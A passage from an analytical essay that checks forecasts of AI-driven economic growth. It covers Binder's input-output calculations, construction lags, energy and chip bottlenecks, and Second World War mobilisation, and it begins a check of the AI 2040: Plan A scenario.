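| People use as much energy as the capital-goods factories | 0.33 | 2.1 years |

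An economy reaches this rate only if its sectors have the right proportions. With 600 units of capital, the best split is 300 in each sector, which produces 300 new units a year. If 400 units are in capital-goods factories and 200 are in power plants, the power plants can run only half the factories, and the economy produces 200 new units a year. The reverse split also produces 200, with half the power plants idle.

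Real tables have hundreds of sectors, but a checker can solve them by repeated guessing:

1. Guess the output of every sector, x.
2. Calculate the capital those outputs tie up, Bx.
3. Calculate the outputs needed to make that much capital, including everything used up or worn out along the way. In matrix notation this is (I − A − D)⁻¹Bx, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Divide each new output by the old one. If all the ratios agree, each of them equals 1/g. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the new outputs.

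In the two-sector economy, a guess of 1 for each sector's output ties up 4 units of capital. Making that capital takes outputs of 4 and 1.33, which are different multiples of the guess. The second round gives 8 and 2.67, twice the first round's output in both sectors, so g is 1/2, or 0.5. For tables of this kind, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees one largest growth rate and one set of proportions that achieves it.

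### Binder's calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 sectors of the American economy, using government tables for 2017. It assumes full automation, otherwise unchanged production methods, and no trade with other countries. The calculation starts with the $27 trillion of private capital in the official statistics and adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, for a total of $34 trillion.

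Robots and computing enter as two more sectors. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the datacentre, and replaces about 130 workers. The number of workers per server depends on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. His plausible range for that figure covers four orders of magnitude.

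The result also depends on how intensively the economy uses its machines, so the series gives it for four levels of use. Each row in the table below includes the changes in the rows above it, and all figures are annual growth rates.

| | As today | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
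| Mines and fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to start work | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

"Full production" means that plants run without idle machines during their present shifts. "Emergency" means that they run around the clock, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance and tool changes. The last column allows no stops. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns.

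These rates assume that machines wear out with age, not use. If wear were proportional to output, the free-labour rate would be about 0.025 lower in the emergency column and 0.09 lower in the last one.

In the emergency column, the growth rate falls from 0.85 to 0.32, and the doubling time rises from 10 months to 2.2 years. Consumption causes half of that fall, lowering the rate by 0.27. Delays lower it by 0.11, scarcer resources by 0.09, and the cost of robots and computing by 0.06.

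The consumption row comes from a standard economic model of saving, in which

growth rate = (g − ρ) / θ.

Here g is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The published figures fit a ρ of 0.1 and a θ of 1.5. Estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2. Over that range, growth in the emergency column would fall from 0.49 to 0.25 a year, and the doubling time would rise from 1.4 to 2.8 years.

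Competition could push saving higher than the model implies. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 per year by reinvesting all their output. If one reinvests only half, the other will produce more than twice as much after two years. But the effect of competition on saving is a guess about politics, and the input-output tables can't be used to test it.

Results for other rich countries are similar. For 16 of them, the free-labour rate at today's level of machine use ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averages 0.54. (The series excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.) These figures come from tables with only 45 sectors, which also give 0.54 for the United States, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. The series attributes this difference to the coarser sectors. That is probably part of the reason, but the two calculations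 also use different capital data.

### The sectors that have to expand

An economy growing at its maximum rate makes mostly buildings, machines and metal.

| Sector | Ratio of the two shares | Share of output at maximum growth | Share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 | 17.1% | 1.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Electronics | 5.8 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
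| Construction | 4.1 | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% | – |
| Datacentres | – | 0.5% | – |

The six existing industries in the table would go from producing about a tenth of American output today to more than three fifths. These shares are calculated at today's prices, which would change a lot, so the ratios are more reliable than the percentages.

Robots make up only 1.4% of output, so a scenario that describes robot factories at length but barely mentions machine tools, steelworks and building sites leaves out most of the production. Because the American economy is far from these proportions, its first doubling would take longer than the growth rate implies.

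### How much the delays matter

The delays row uses a construction lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures. A six-month lag corresponds to about a year of construction. The table below shows other combinations, starting from the emergency rate of 0.79.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
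| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Equipment matters about as much as buildings, because each makes up roughly half of the capital. Delivering every machine three months late lowers the growth rate by 0.09, and finishing every building three months late lowers it by 0.06. Scenarios tend to give construction times for factories but ignore how long machines take to transport, install and test.

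The single-loop delay equation, g = W(aτ)/τ, is a good check on the table. With a growth rate without lags (a) of 0.79 and a lag (τ) of six months on everything, it gives 0.59, almost the same as the 0.58 from 398 sectors. Someone without the full tables can therefore use this equation to get a close estimate, as long as someone else has supplied a.

Even the worst combination in the table allows a doubling every 18 months. That combination includes a two-year lag for structures, which corresponds to about four years of construction.

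### Running out of oil

Oil could slow growth more than any other resource. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that about 500 billion barrels, a third of all the oil ever extracted, went into building the capital that exists today. About 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, counting the fuel for transport and other uses during the build-out. Growing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Gas would become a problem once the economy was about eight to ten times its current size, and coal would not run out.

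These figures are rough, and they assume the whole economy grows, whereas the fastest route would expand mainly heavy industry. But at 1.2 years per doubling, the economy would reach a limit of about four times today's capital in about two and a half years. Construction of the replacement for oil would therefore have to start almost at the beginning.

The replacements need more capital. The next table shows what the emergency growth rate would be if a single source supplied all energy. The rates account for robots and computing but not for delays.

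| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 1 year |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

The summary that ends at 0.32 is more optimistic than this. Its allowance for mines and fuels is meant to cover the switch to renewable power but lowers the rate only to 0.70. Starting from 0.45 instead, the same lags lower the rate to about 0.40, a doubling time of 1.7 years, and the same level of consumption lowers it further to about 0.20, a doubling time of 3.5 years. Binder accepts in his later essay that an economy that gave up fossil fuels and reinvested everything would take closer to two years than one to double. Four hours of batteries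 would also not last through a night.

### How much better methods could add

All these rates are based on the production methods of 2017, which companies chose because workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Part 3 of the series estimates how fast the automated economy could grow if it could switch to other methods that exist or once existed. Its central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

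The best-supported change is to stop building and buying things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll services and drivers' cabs. With construction at the fastest demonstrated speeds, this change gives a rate of 0.88.

Part 3 then considers three further changes:

- AI could run every factory as well as the best ones run now. Plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, but much of that gap reflects location, pricing and errors in the data. Part 3 counts about a third of it, and the gain in growth is modest.
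- Companies could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so nearly all of that life comes when the machine no longer matters.
- Robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage, so it would pay to use more labour and less equipment.

All four changes together raise the rate to about 1.3 or 1.4, but the last two are weakly supported. The AI model Claude estimated the limits on how cheap each kind of machine could become, and no measurements support those estimates. The estimates of how easily labour can replace equipment come from small changes in wages, but Part 3 applies them to a wage fall of more than 90%.

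Part 3 looks for faster growth by using older production methods. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and the growth rate they allow has more than halved since then because companies have steadily replaced workers with equipment. A 1947 steel mill needs many more workers but less capital per ton, which is an advantage when labour is nearly free. For each of 97 sectors whose products are comparable over time, a computer picks the best method from five different years. The rate is 1.12 when the calculation uses only products that can be compared in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and leaves out what human workers need. Including less comparable products and the other changes raises it to between 1.7 and 1.8.

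The higher figures are somewhat doubtful. Old tables contain errors, and a procedure that always picks the method with the lowest requirements will tend to pick methods whose requirements are mistakenly low. Part 3 also doesn't recalculate the effect of scarcer resources. For existing technology, a rate of around 0.9 to 1.1 before consumption is defensible, but anything closer to 2 is speculative.

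### When dollars stand in for tonnes

The tables record dollars, because nobody could track millions of products in their own units. This is less of a problem than it seems, because a change in prices can leave the growth limit the same. Suppose energy in the two-sector economy triples in price. A dollar's worth of capital goods now uses 90 cents of energy instead of 30, but a dollar's worth of energy ties up $1 of capital instead of $3. The equations become e = 0.9m + 0.1e and m = g(m + e), and g is still 0.5.

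That works only if each sector sells one product at one price. Real sectors sell a mixture, and the growing economy may need a different mixture from the one in the table. Suppose the energy sector consists of two equally large parts, one tying up 1 unit of capital per unit of output and the other 5. The average is still 3, but g falls from 0.5 to 0.375 if the growing economy can use only output from the part that ties up more capital, and rises to 0.75 if it can use only output from the other part.

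So averaging can make growth look either too fast or too slow. The comparison between 45 and 398 sectors suggests that coarse tables understate growth on the whole, but they can still overstate it if one essential product is much harder to make than the others in its row.

### The dispute over chips

Advanced computer chips are the most likely case. A reader commenting on Part 1 suggested that doubling cutting-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that chip production could be difficult to double every year with current technology. The reader still thought a fast industrial explosion was likely, but wanted someone to analyse the problem.

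Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that Part 1 is about an economy already arranged for fast growth. In such an economy, chips are a small part of all capital even at pessimistic costs, and a longer lead time only means that more chip factories must be under construction at once. He doubted that chips would be a bottleneck in the transition from today's economy, but he had not looked into it in detail and acknowledged that one might be hidden inside a larger sector. He said this should be easy to fix and put it on his to-do list.

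The reader was not convinced, and replied that whether chips are a bottleneck depends on whether more spending can speed up the expansion of a very complex industry with long lead times. The reader added that the shortage might not appear until the fourth doubling. Someone else in the thread said that production of the most advanced chips might be hard to expand quickly, but that older kinds would be much easier.

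Binder's reply is right about cost, but cost is only part of the objection. A balanced-growth model assumes that every sector grows at the same rate, g. A difficult sector can slow the economy by needing more inputs, more capital or more time, but the tables don't show how fast its suppliers have managed to expand. They also date from 2017, before chip makers used extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on today's chips, in mass production. The tables have 398 sectors, but the capital data cover only about 70 groups of industries. A chip factory is therefore assigned the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of its group, and giving advanced chips their own row would not help without new data on what their factories cost.

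The effect of higher costs is easier to test. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as assumed, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. Binder writes in his essay that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which is hard to reconcile with his own table. 1/g rises roughly in proportion to the added cost, by about 0.1 years for each multiple of the central cost. If that continued, costs a hundred times as high would give a doubling time of nearly eight years. Robot bodies won't cost $3 million each, but computing could cost a hundred times the assumed amount, because Carlsmith's range for the computation needed to match the brain is so wide. In the comments, djbinder concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but he expects them to fall quickly.

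There are enough figures on lithography for a rough test of the rate of supply. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, to be the main constraint on the growth of AI computing by 2030. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with him, puts production at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. By then there would be about 700 machines in total, which could make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

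In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server draws about 12 kilowatts and does the work of 130 people, so an annual output of 200 gigawatts of chips adds the work of 2.2 billion. If chips last five years and the stock grows at 0.59 a year, that output can sustain a stock doing the work of about 2.7 billion people (2.2 billion divided by the sum of 0.59 for growth and 0.2 for replacement). Lithography would then not limit growth until AI did as much work as most of the world's labour force. But if each worker's job takes a hundred times as much computing, the limit falls to the work of 27 million people, less than a fifth of the American labour force.

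Chatbots and other uses of AI would also use some of the chips, so the real limits are lower. Once the economy reached them, growth would slow sharply unless ASML and its suppliers expanded much faster than the forecast in the notes, because 100 new machines a year would add only 14% to a stock of 700. Older chips, which factories can make without EUV machines, could do some of the work but would use more electricity.

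Part 3 addresses one piece of the objection by giving each sector its own construction lag and adding commissioning time for chip factories and other complicated plants. The overall rate hardly changes. But Part 3 still uses the same 398 sectors, so it doesn't test whether the supply of lithography machines could keep up.

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) finds that a shortage of skilled people limits how much AI computing the industry can add by 2034, although a significant expansion still seems plausible. Full automation would remove that shortage, so the result is more relevant to the years before full automation than to Binder's model.

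The dispute now depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker and how fast the makers of lithography machines could expand if money were not a constraint. Neither number is well known. The first matters more, because at Binder's central estimate the industry has several doublings in which to overcome the limit on lithography expansion.

### If automation is incomplete

The calculation assumes full automation, and the tables can't show whether it will happen. Vasco Grilo makes this point when sharing Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder. He thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but show "very little about its likelihood".

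Binder argues that a few tasks that resist automation would not matter much at first. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can do it, and production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short. That is 4.3 doublings, or about five years at 1.2 years each. He expects AI to work out how to automate the remaining tasks in that time. The argument assumes the freed workers can do the remaining jobs in the places where those jobs are. It also assumes that the hardest tasks can be automated within five years, and Jones and Tonetti expect those tasks to hold back growth the longest.

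Binder argues more broadly that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, since no combination of scarce resources and construction delays could hold a fully automated economy to today's growth rate. Even if all energy came from solar panels and batteries, new capital arrived with the same lags as before, and people consumed four fifths of what was left after replacing worn-out machines, the economy would still grow about 9% a year and double every eight years. That is more than twice today's growth rate but far short of doubling every year, so anyone proposing a scenario that needs yearly doubling has to defend its assumptions about energy and saving as well as robots.

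## Redirecting today's industry: why the first doubling takes longest

The United States makes too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals to start at its balanced growth rate. It would have to build up its machine and metal industries before everything else could grow quickly. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* continues Binder's input-output calculation to account for this build-up. His central estimate is that energy output would take four to five years to double and a little over two more years to double again.

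### An economy with too few machines

The two-sector economy from the previous section shows why the start is slow. Suppose it produces 200 units of energy a year but only 40 units of capital goods. Each unit of capital goods takes 0.3 units of energy to make, and each unit of energy takes 0.1, so the capital-goods factories use 12 units of energy a year, the power plants use 20, and people use the other 168. Suppose also that people keep using 168 units a year and that nothing wears out.

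All the energy is already in use, so every new capital-goods factory needs new power plants, and half of the new capital has to go into each sector. Output of capital goods then grows at the balanced growth rate, g = 0.5, from the first day and doubles every 1.4 years. Energy output takes much longer to reach that rate.

| Energy output | Output of capital goods | Years from the start | Years for this doubling |
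|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 0 | – |
| 400 | 640 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 800 | 1,840 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,600 | 4,240 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

New power plants add only about 4% to energy output in the first year, because industry makes just 40 units of capital goods a year, while existing power plants are worth 600 units (3 for each unit of yearly energy output). Energy output doubles only once output of capital goods has grown sixteenfold.

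The quickest way to double energy output is to expand power plants and capital-goods factories in balance for 4.2 years and then build only power plants for one more year, which takes 5.2 years in total. Putting all new capital into power plants from the start would take 15 years, because the capital-goods factories would never expand.

This is an example of the turnpike theorem, which the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow described in 1958. A driver going a long way gets there fastest by taking the turnpike (an American toll motorway), even if it is a detour, and leaving it near the destination. Similarly, the fastest way to reach almost any distant production goal is to move the economy towards its fastest-growing mix, keep it there for most of the time, and switch to the desired product at the end.

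The theorem is useful for checking scenarios because many of them don't specify what the AI ultimately wants to produce. The final goal makes little difference to the early steps if the period is long enough, but it does matter over a short period. If the deadline in the example were less than a year away, it would be best to build only power plants.

### An automated industry beside the ordinary economy

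Part 2 also contains a simpler estimate. Suppose investors build a fully automated industry alongside the existing economy. It reinvests everything it makes, and each year it also receives a fraction s of the ordinary economy's output. If v is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, the new industry produces as much as the old economy, and total output has doubled, after

t = ln(1 + gv/s) / g.

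About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Binder treats this as the most that the new industry could receive, because it would have no use for most of the rest of GDP. He calculates that the first doubling would take about five years at 13% of GDP and about twelve years at 0.1%. (With g at 0.6 and v at 3, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years.) Investing 130 times less therefore makes the first doubling take less than three times as long. A scenario in which only a few companies believe in the project can still end with a huge automated industry, but several years later.

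This estimate assumes that the investors can always buy the goods they need. An economy with few machine makers can't supply unlimited machines, however much anyone pays, so Binder also models the sectors separately.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

The fuller model covers 71 sectors of the American economy, because the 398-sector version would take too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No sector can produce more than its capital allows. New construction can use only the output left after subtracting the inputs used in production, replacements for worn-out capital, and consumption. Consumption and net exports stay as they are today. The planner aims for the largest possible economy at a fixed date, with sectors in the proportions that grow fastest.

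The table shows how many years the output of utilities, Binder's measure of energy, takes to reach two, four and eight times today's level if new capital starts working immediately.

| Output of utilities | Free labour, machines run as today | Robots and computing have a cost, machines run as today | Robots and computing have a cost, machines run around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
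| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| One doubling at the balanced growth rate | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The first doubling takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as the balanced growth rate implies. By the third doubling, the difference has almost disappeared.

Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it is now very small compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Energy takes the longest because the economy already produces a lot of it, which leaves less room for a quick increase, and because power plants need a lot of capital.

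Binder considers energy the best single measure of the economy's size because everything needs it, so his first doubling is a demanding milestone. A scenario can have many robots well before energy output doubles. In the round-the-clock case, the model has more than 20 million robots in about year 4.

He compares this 20 million with Denain and Rivière's estimate that the supply of reducers could support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. The 20 million is a stock and the estimate is a flow, so the stock has to be converted to annual production first. If robots last five years and their number doubles yearly, having 20 million in service requires production of about 18 million a year. Production a year earlier, three years after the start, would be about 9 million. Denain and Rivière also allow three years after a jump in demand, and 9 million is within their range, so the two estimates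 agree fairly well.

### Adding delays, saving and old capital

With the construction lags from Binder's earlier calculation, which average 0.3 to 0.5 years, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4. A half-year lag on everything adds 1.7 years, more than three times its own length, because the economy has to build several generations of machines before energy output doubles, and the lag delays each generation.

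Saving also affects how quickly energy output grows. The next table shows the years until output doubles, with the years until it quadruples in brackets, assuming round-the-clock operation.

| Share of GDP that people save | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| At most 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| At most 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

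Saving more than about 70% of GDP doesn't speed up growth, because the machine and metal industries are already expanding as fast as they can. The model also keeps consumption at or above today's level, so in the first years people save less than the limit if that is needed to maintain consumption.

Even a 30% saving rate is high for the United States, where private investment is about 18% of GDP. With a 20% saving rate and no lag, energy output takes just under six years to double. A half-year lag raises that to about seven years if it adds as much time as it does at 30%.

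Reusing old capital helps surprisingly little. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops and offices that a fast-growing economy would not need more of. Binder lets the planner demolish or convert any of it and recover part of its value. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, energy output doubles only a few months sooner, because most of the old capital still serves people whose living standards the model protects, and houses are little use for building factories.

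The central estimate of four to five years assumes a moderate lag, a realistic saving rate, and machines that all run around the clock. At today's hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double even without lags or limits on saving, so six years or more would be a better estimate if round-the-clock operation proved impractical.

### What the model leaves out

The planner knows the future and controls every investment, so it never builds a steelworks in the wrong place or waits for a price to rise before ordering a press. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity and move their money.

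The model also assumes full automation on the first day. In a comment on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder adds that it assumes the research needed to create the AI and robot workers is already complete. Part 2 acknowledges that automated builders may need time to learn, so early projects could take longer than later ones. The growth rates in Part 2's three cases leave out the extra capital needed for poorer mines and scarcer fuels, which Binder includes in his earlier calculation.

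Other simplifications make the estimate too slow. It starts from today's economy, but companies will probably have shifted towards robots, datacentres and machinery before full automation arrives. The versions with lags assume that no factories are under construction on the first day. Net exports are also fixed, so the United States can't speed up the change by importing more machinery. A country that already makes more machines for its size would start closer to the right mix.

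Binder leaves the combined effect for future work. The model gives a reasonable estimate of how fast industry could change if everyone acted sensibly and at once, so a scenario has to add the delay before they do.

### How fast industries have switched in wartime

No fully automated economy exists, so the closest evidence comes from countries that suddenly had to make different things. Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after six jumps in demand caused by wars. The first two columns of figures show annual production as a multiple of the previous year's.

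| Product | Before | After | Doubling time after | Increase in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months | 0.81 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months | 0.55 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months | 0.37 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months | 1.54 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 2.5 years | 0.17 |
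| US and European shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months | 0.53 |

In the cases they consider most comparable to robots, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, which raises g by 0.34 to 0.79. They infer that established kinds of robot could double every 10 to 16 months after a similar jump in demand. The range should be wider for robotic arms, because their production grows by only 9% a year, so the smaller increase in g gives a doubling time of 20 months.

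The drone figures probably cover all kinds of drones. Denain and Rivière also report that production of first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small piloted craft used in Ukraine, grew from workshop scale to more than 2 million a year, far faster than 32% growth.

The cases differ in where the new capacity came from. American tanks came largely from converted factories, including car and locomotive plants. Aircraft makers relied more on new factories. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) notes that several opened in 1943, each specialising in one model. Synthetic rubber needed an almost entirely new industry, while drone makers started in workshops without purpose-built production lines. Shell makers and Soviet tank makers could expand an existing industry.

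Some products, such as trucks, needed neither new nor converted plants because the army could take them straight from civilian production lines. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest this is why American output of combat and motor vehicles shows no sudden change in trend after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, while output of most other munitions does.

Converting factories can also cause shortages of what they used to make. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, repeats an official complaint that truck plants switched to aircraft and left the country short of trucks later. If a scenario converts car factories to robot production, reviewers should check whether its mines and building sites still need the vehicles.

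These growth rates are much faster than Binder's for energy, but they don't contradict his because they describe single products that began as a small part of the economy, like machinery in his model. American munitions output rose 22-fold between 1940 and 1944, from $2.8 billion to $61.3 billion at constant prices, doubling about every 11 months. According to Gropman, the whole economy grew 52% between 1939 and 1944. At that rate it would take more than eight years to double.

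### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In 1942, American economists made a check much like the ones described here. President Roosevelt had asked industry to build 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, and had just created the War Production Board to coordinate the effort. The board's Planning Committee, under the economist Robert Nathan, first met on 20 February.

According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), Nathan presented an analysis concluding that the country could produce $40 billion worth of munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943. In December, the needs for 1942 had totaled $35 billion, but new plans for ships, factories and aid to allies had since raised them to $47 billion. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, decided to aim for $47 billion anyway.

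The estimates amounted to about 37% of expected national income in 1942 and 48% in 1943. Binder's saving rates of 30% and 50% are therefore close to what these economists thought a country could set aside for a world war. People might not accept saving that much in peacetime.

At the same meeting, committee member Thomas Blaisdell urged the others to define goals as rates of production instead of grand totals. A programme can have a plausible total and still need an impossible rate in its last few months.

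Simon Kuznets, who led the committee's research staff, produced a more detailed study in March. He compared the programme with national output, raw materials, industrial facilities and labour, according to *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the Hoover Institution's review of a book about the dispute. Kuznets expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel and explosives in 1942, and thought the materials for the 1943 programme would be impossible to find. Supplying enough of some machine tools to meet the 1942 requirement would take more than two years. The programme also needed more workers than the country had.

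Stacy May, the board's leading statistician, was on the same side. The government had based its original goals on his balance sheet of American, British and Canadian stocks and production.

In the first half of 1942, the military and other agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, which was more than the economy had produced in any previous year. Officials gave so many contracts top priority that the rating no longer guaranteed materials, and people at the time called it a "hunting license." The government responded by adding ever higher ratings, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff. In July the government had to cut the shipbuilding programme because there wasn't enough steel plate.

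The argument came to a head that autumn, when the economists presented their findings to the military. Nathan had asked for separate estimates of what was feasible at once, with an all-out effort, and under ideal conditions. General Brehon Somervell, who ran army supply, replied that the data were unreliable and the differences too small to justify changing the goals. He wanted the report to be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men".

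Somervell had a point about the totals, because February's $47 billion was only 18% above what the economists thought possible, and nobody could estimate wartime output that precisely. But a two-year shortage of machine tools is much harder to dismiss as statistical error. HistoryNet describes a disagreement between people who thought about finished weapons and people who thought about materials. If inputs weren't balanced, the country might have ended up with tanks without treads.

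After two weeks the sides compromised. The military accepted that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production". Nelson agreed to the Controlled Materials Plan. Under the plan, the board divided steel, copper and aluminium among the agencies, and the agencies passed their shares on to contractors. The economists' recommendation to spread the 1942 goals over 1943 also meant postponing a major invasion of Europe until at least 1944.

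### Were the economists right?

Their estimates are hard to check because weapons had no normal market prices. The table compares the February estimates with later measures of what industry produced, in billions of dollars.

| Measure | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1942 estimate, munitions and war construction | 40 | 60 |
| War Production Board, munitions only | 31.6 | 56.4 |
| War Production Board, munitions, construction and new plant | 66.1 | 79.8 |
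| Kuznets, gross war output adjusted for inefficiency | 28.7 | 48.2 |

The board's broader measure is well above the estimate, and the measure Kuznets preferred is well below it. They use different prices and cover different things, so neither is a fair test of the estimate. All three measures show a large increase in 1943, and the economists were right to expect that much of the output would come later than the military wanted.

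The check also changed the programme, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the check. By late 1943 the government had enough weapons on the way and was cutting orders, so production fell. Wartime output therefore doesn't show how much industry could have made at its limit.

Historians disagree about how much the dispute mattered. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, argues that Kuznets and Nathan immediately affected war spending in 1942 and 1943. The Hoover Institution's reviewer is favourable to the economists but considers it hyperbole for the book's subtitle to credit them with winning the war.

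Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt the importance of the Controlled Materials Plan. Many historians, including Rockoff in an earlier book, had credited it with the surge in production between 1942 and 1943. But the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Supplies of the three metals were also close to sufficient by then. Statistical tests found most of the upward breaks in January 1942 and none that matched the plan.

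They argue that weapons came late because factories take time to build, and that high profits attracted producers much as gold had attracted miners to California in 1849. This is a strong argument that the plan didn't cause the surge, but the feasibility study could still have been right that the goals were too high, even if the remedy came too late to matter.

### From wartime industry to automated industry

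The war cases are good evidence that an industrial country can switch to making different products within two or three years, including some it has hardly made before. They also support Binder's result that some sectors can multiply their output while the whole economy grows slowly. But they don't test the part of his model in which industry keeps doubling.

Most wartime output went into weapons, which can't build factories. The government also invested heavily in new plants, and *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* cites an estimate that this raised the economy's productive capacity by as much as 50%. But officials began to restrict new factories in the spring of 1942, because the country was building more than it could supply with materials and workers. A historian whom Gropman quotes says some of those plants never had a realistic prospect of getting raw materials. A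 self-reproducing industry would need successive rounds of construction, and the wartime build-out was a single large one.

The United States also started with a lot of slack. About 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, and the Depression had left factories underused. An automated economy could get a similar one-off gain by running its existing machines around the clock. Binder's fastest case already includes that gain, so adding a wartime speed-up would count it twice.

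Labour is the biggest difference from the Second World War. Kuznets ranked it as the most fundamental limit after foreign raw materials, and full automation would remove that limit. Robots could also share skills immediately, whereas aircraft makers in 1942 had to take experienced workers off production to train new ones. Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 war industries were about 75% as efficient as comparable industries had been before the war.

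Some of that inefficiency would remain with robots, because manufacturers also needed long production runs to find the best way to make each model. Of the shortages Kuznets listed, automation would directly end only the shortage of workers. An automated build-out could therefore begin with the same shortage of machine tools as in 1942, even with unlimited workers.

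## A complete check of one scenario, AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree around 2029 to slow AI research and open it to inspection, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The team recommends the treaty, but the economic growth in the scenario is what they expect to happen under it, so a reader can check that growth like any other forecast.

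### Collecting the claims

Coauthors Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean explain the economic side in Reserve's podcast interview *Buying Into the Singularity*. Kokotajlo discusses some of the same points in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, adds figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The last column of the table converts each claim to a growth rate where possible.

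| Date | Claim | Stock or flow | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | Robots can do every job in the robot supply chain, from mining to chips | Neither (a start date) | – |
| Early 2030s | Without limits, the number of robots would double every 1 to 12 months | Growth of a stock | 0.69 to 8.3 |
| About two years into the robot boom | 90% of chip-making capacity is less than two years old | Share of a stock | 1.15 |
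| 2032 | Governments cap robots and chips so that the economy doubles about once a year | Growth of a flow | 0.69 |
| 2032–33 | GDP grows by about 85% a year | Growth of a flow | 0.62 |
| 2033 to 2035 | A yearly dividend rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million per person | Flow | 2.08 |
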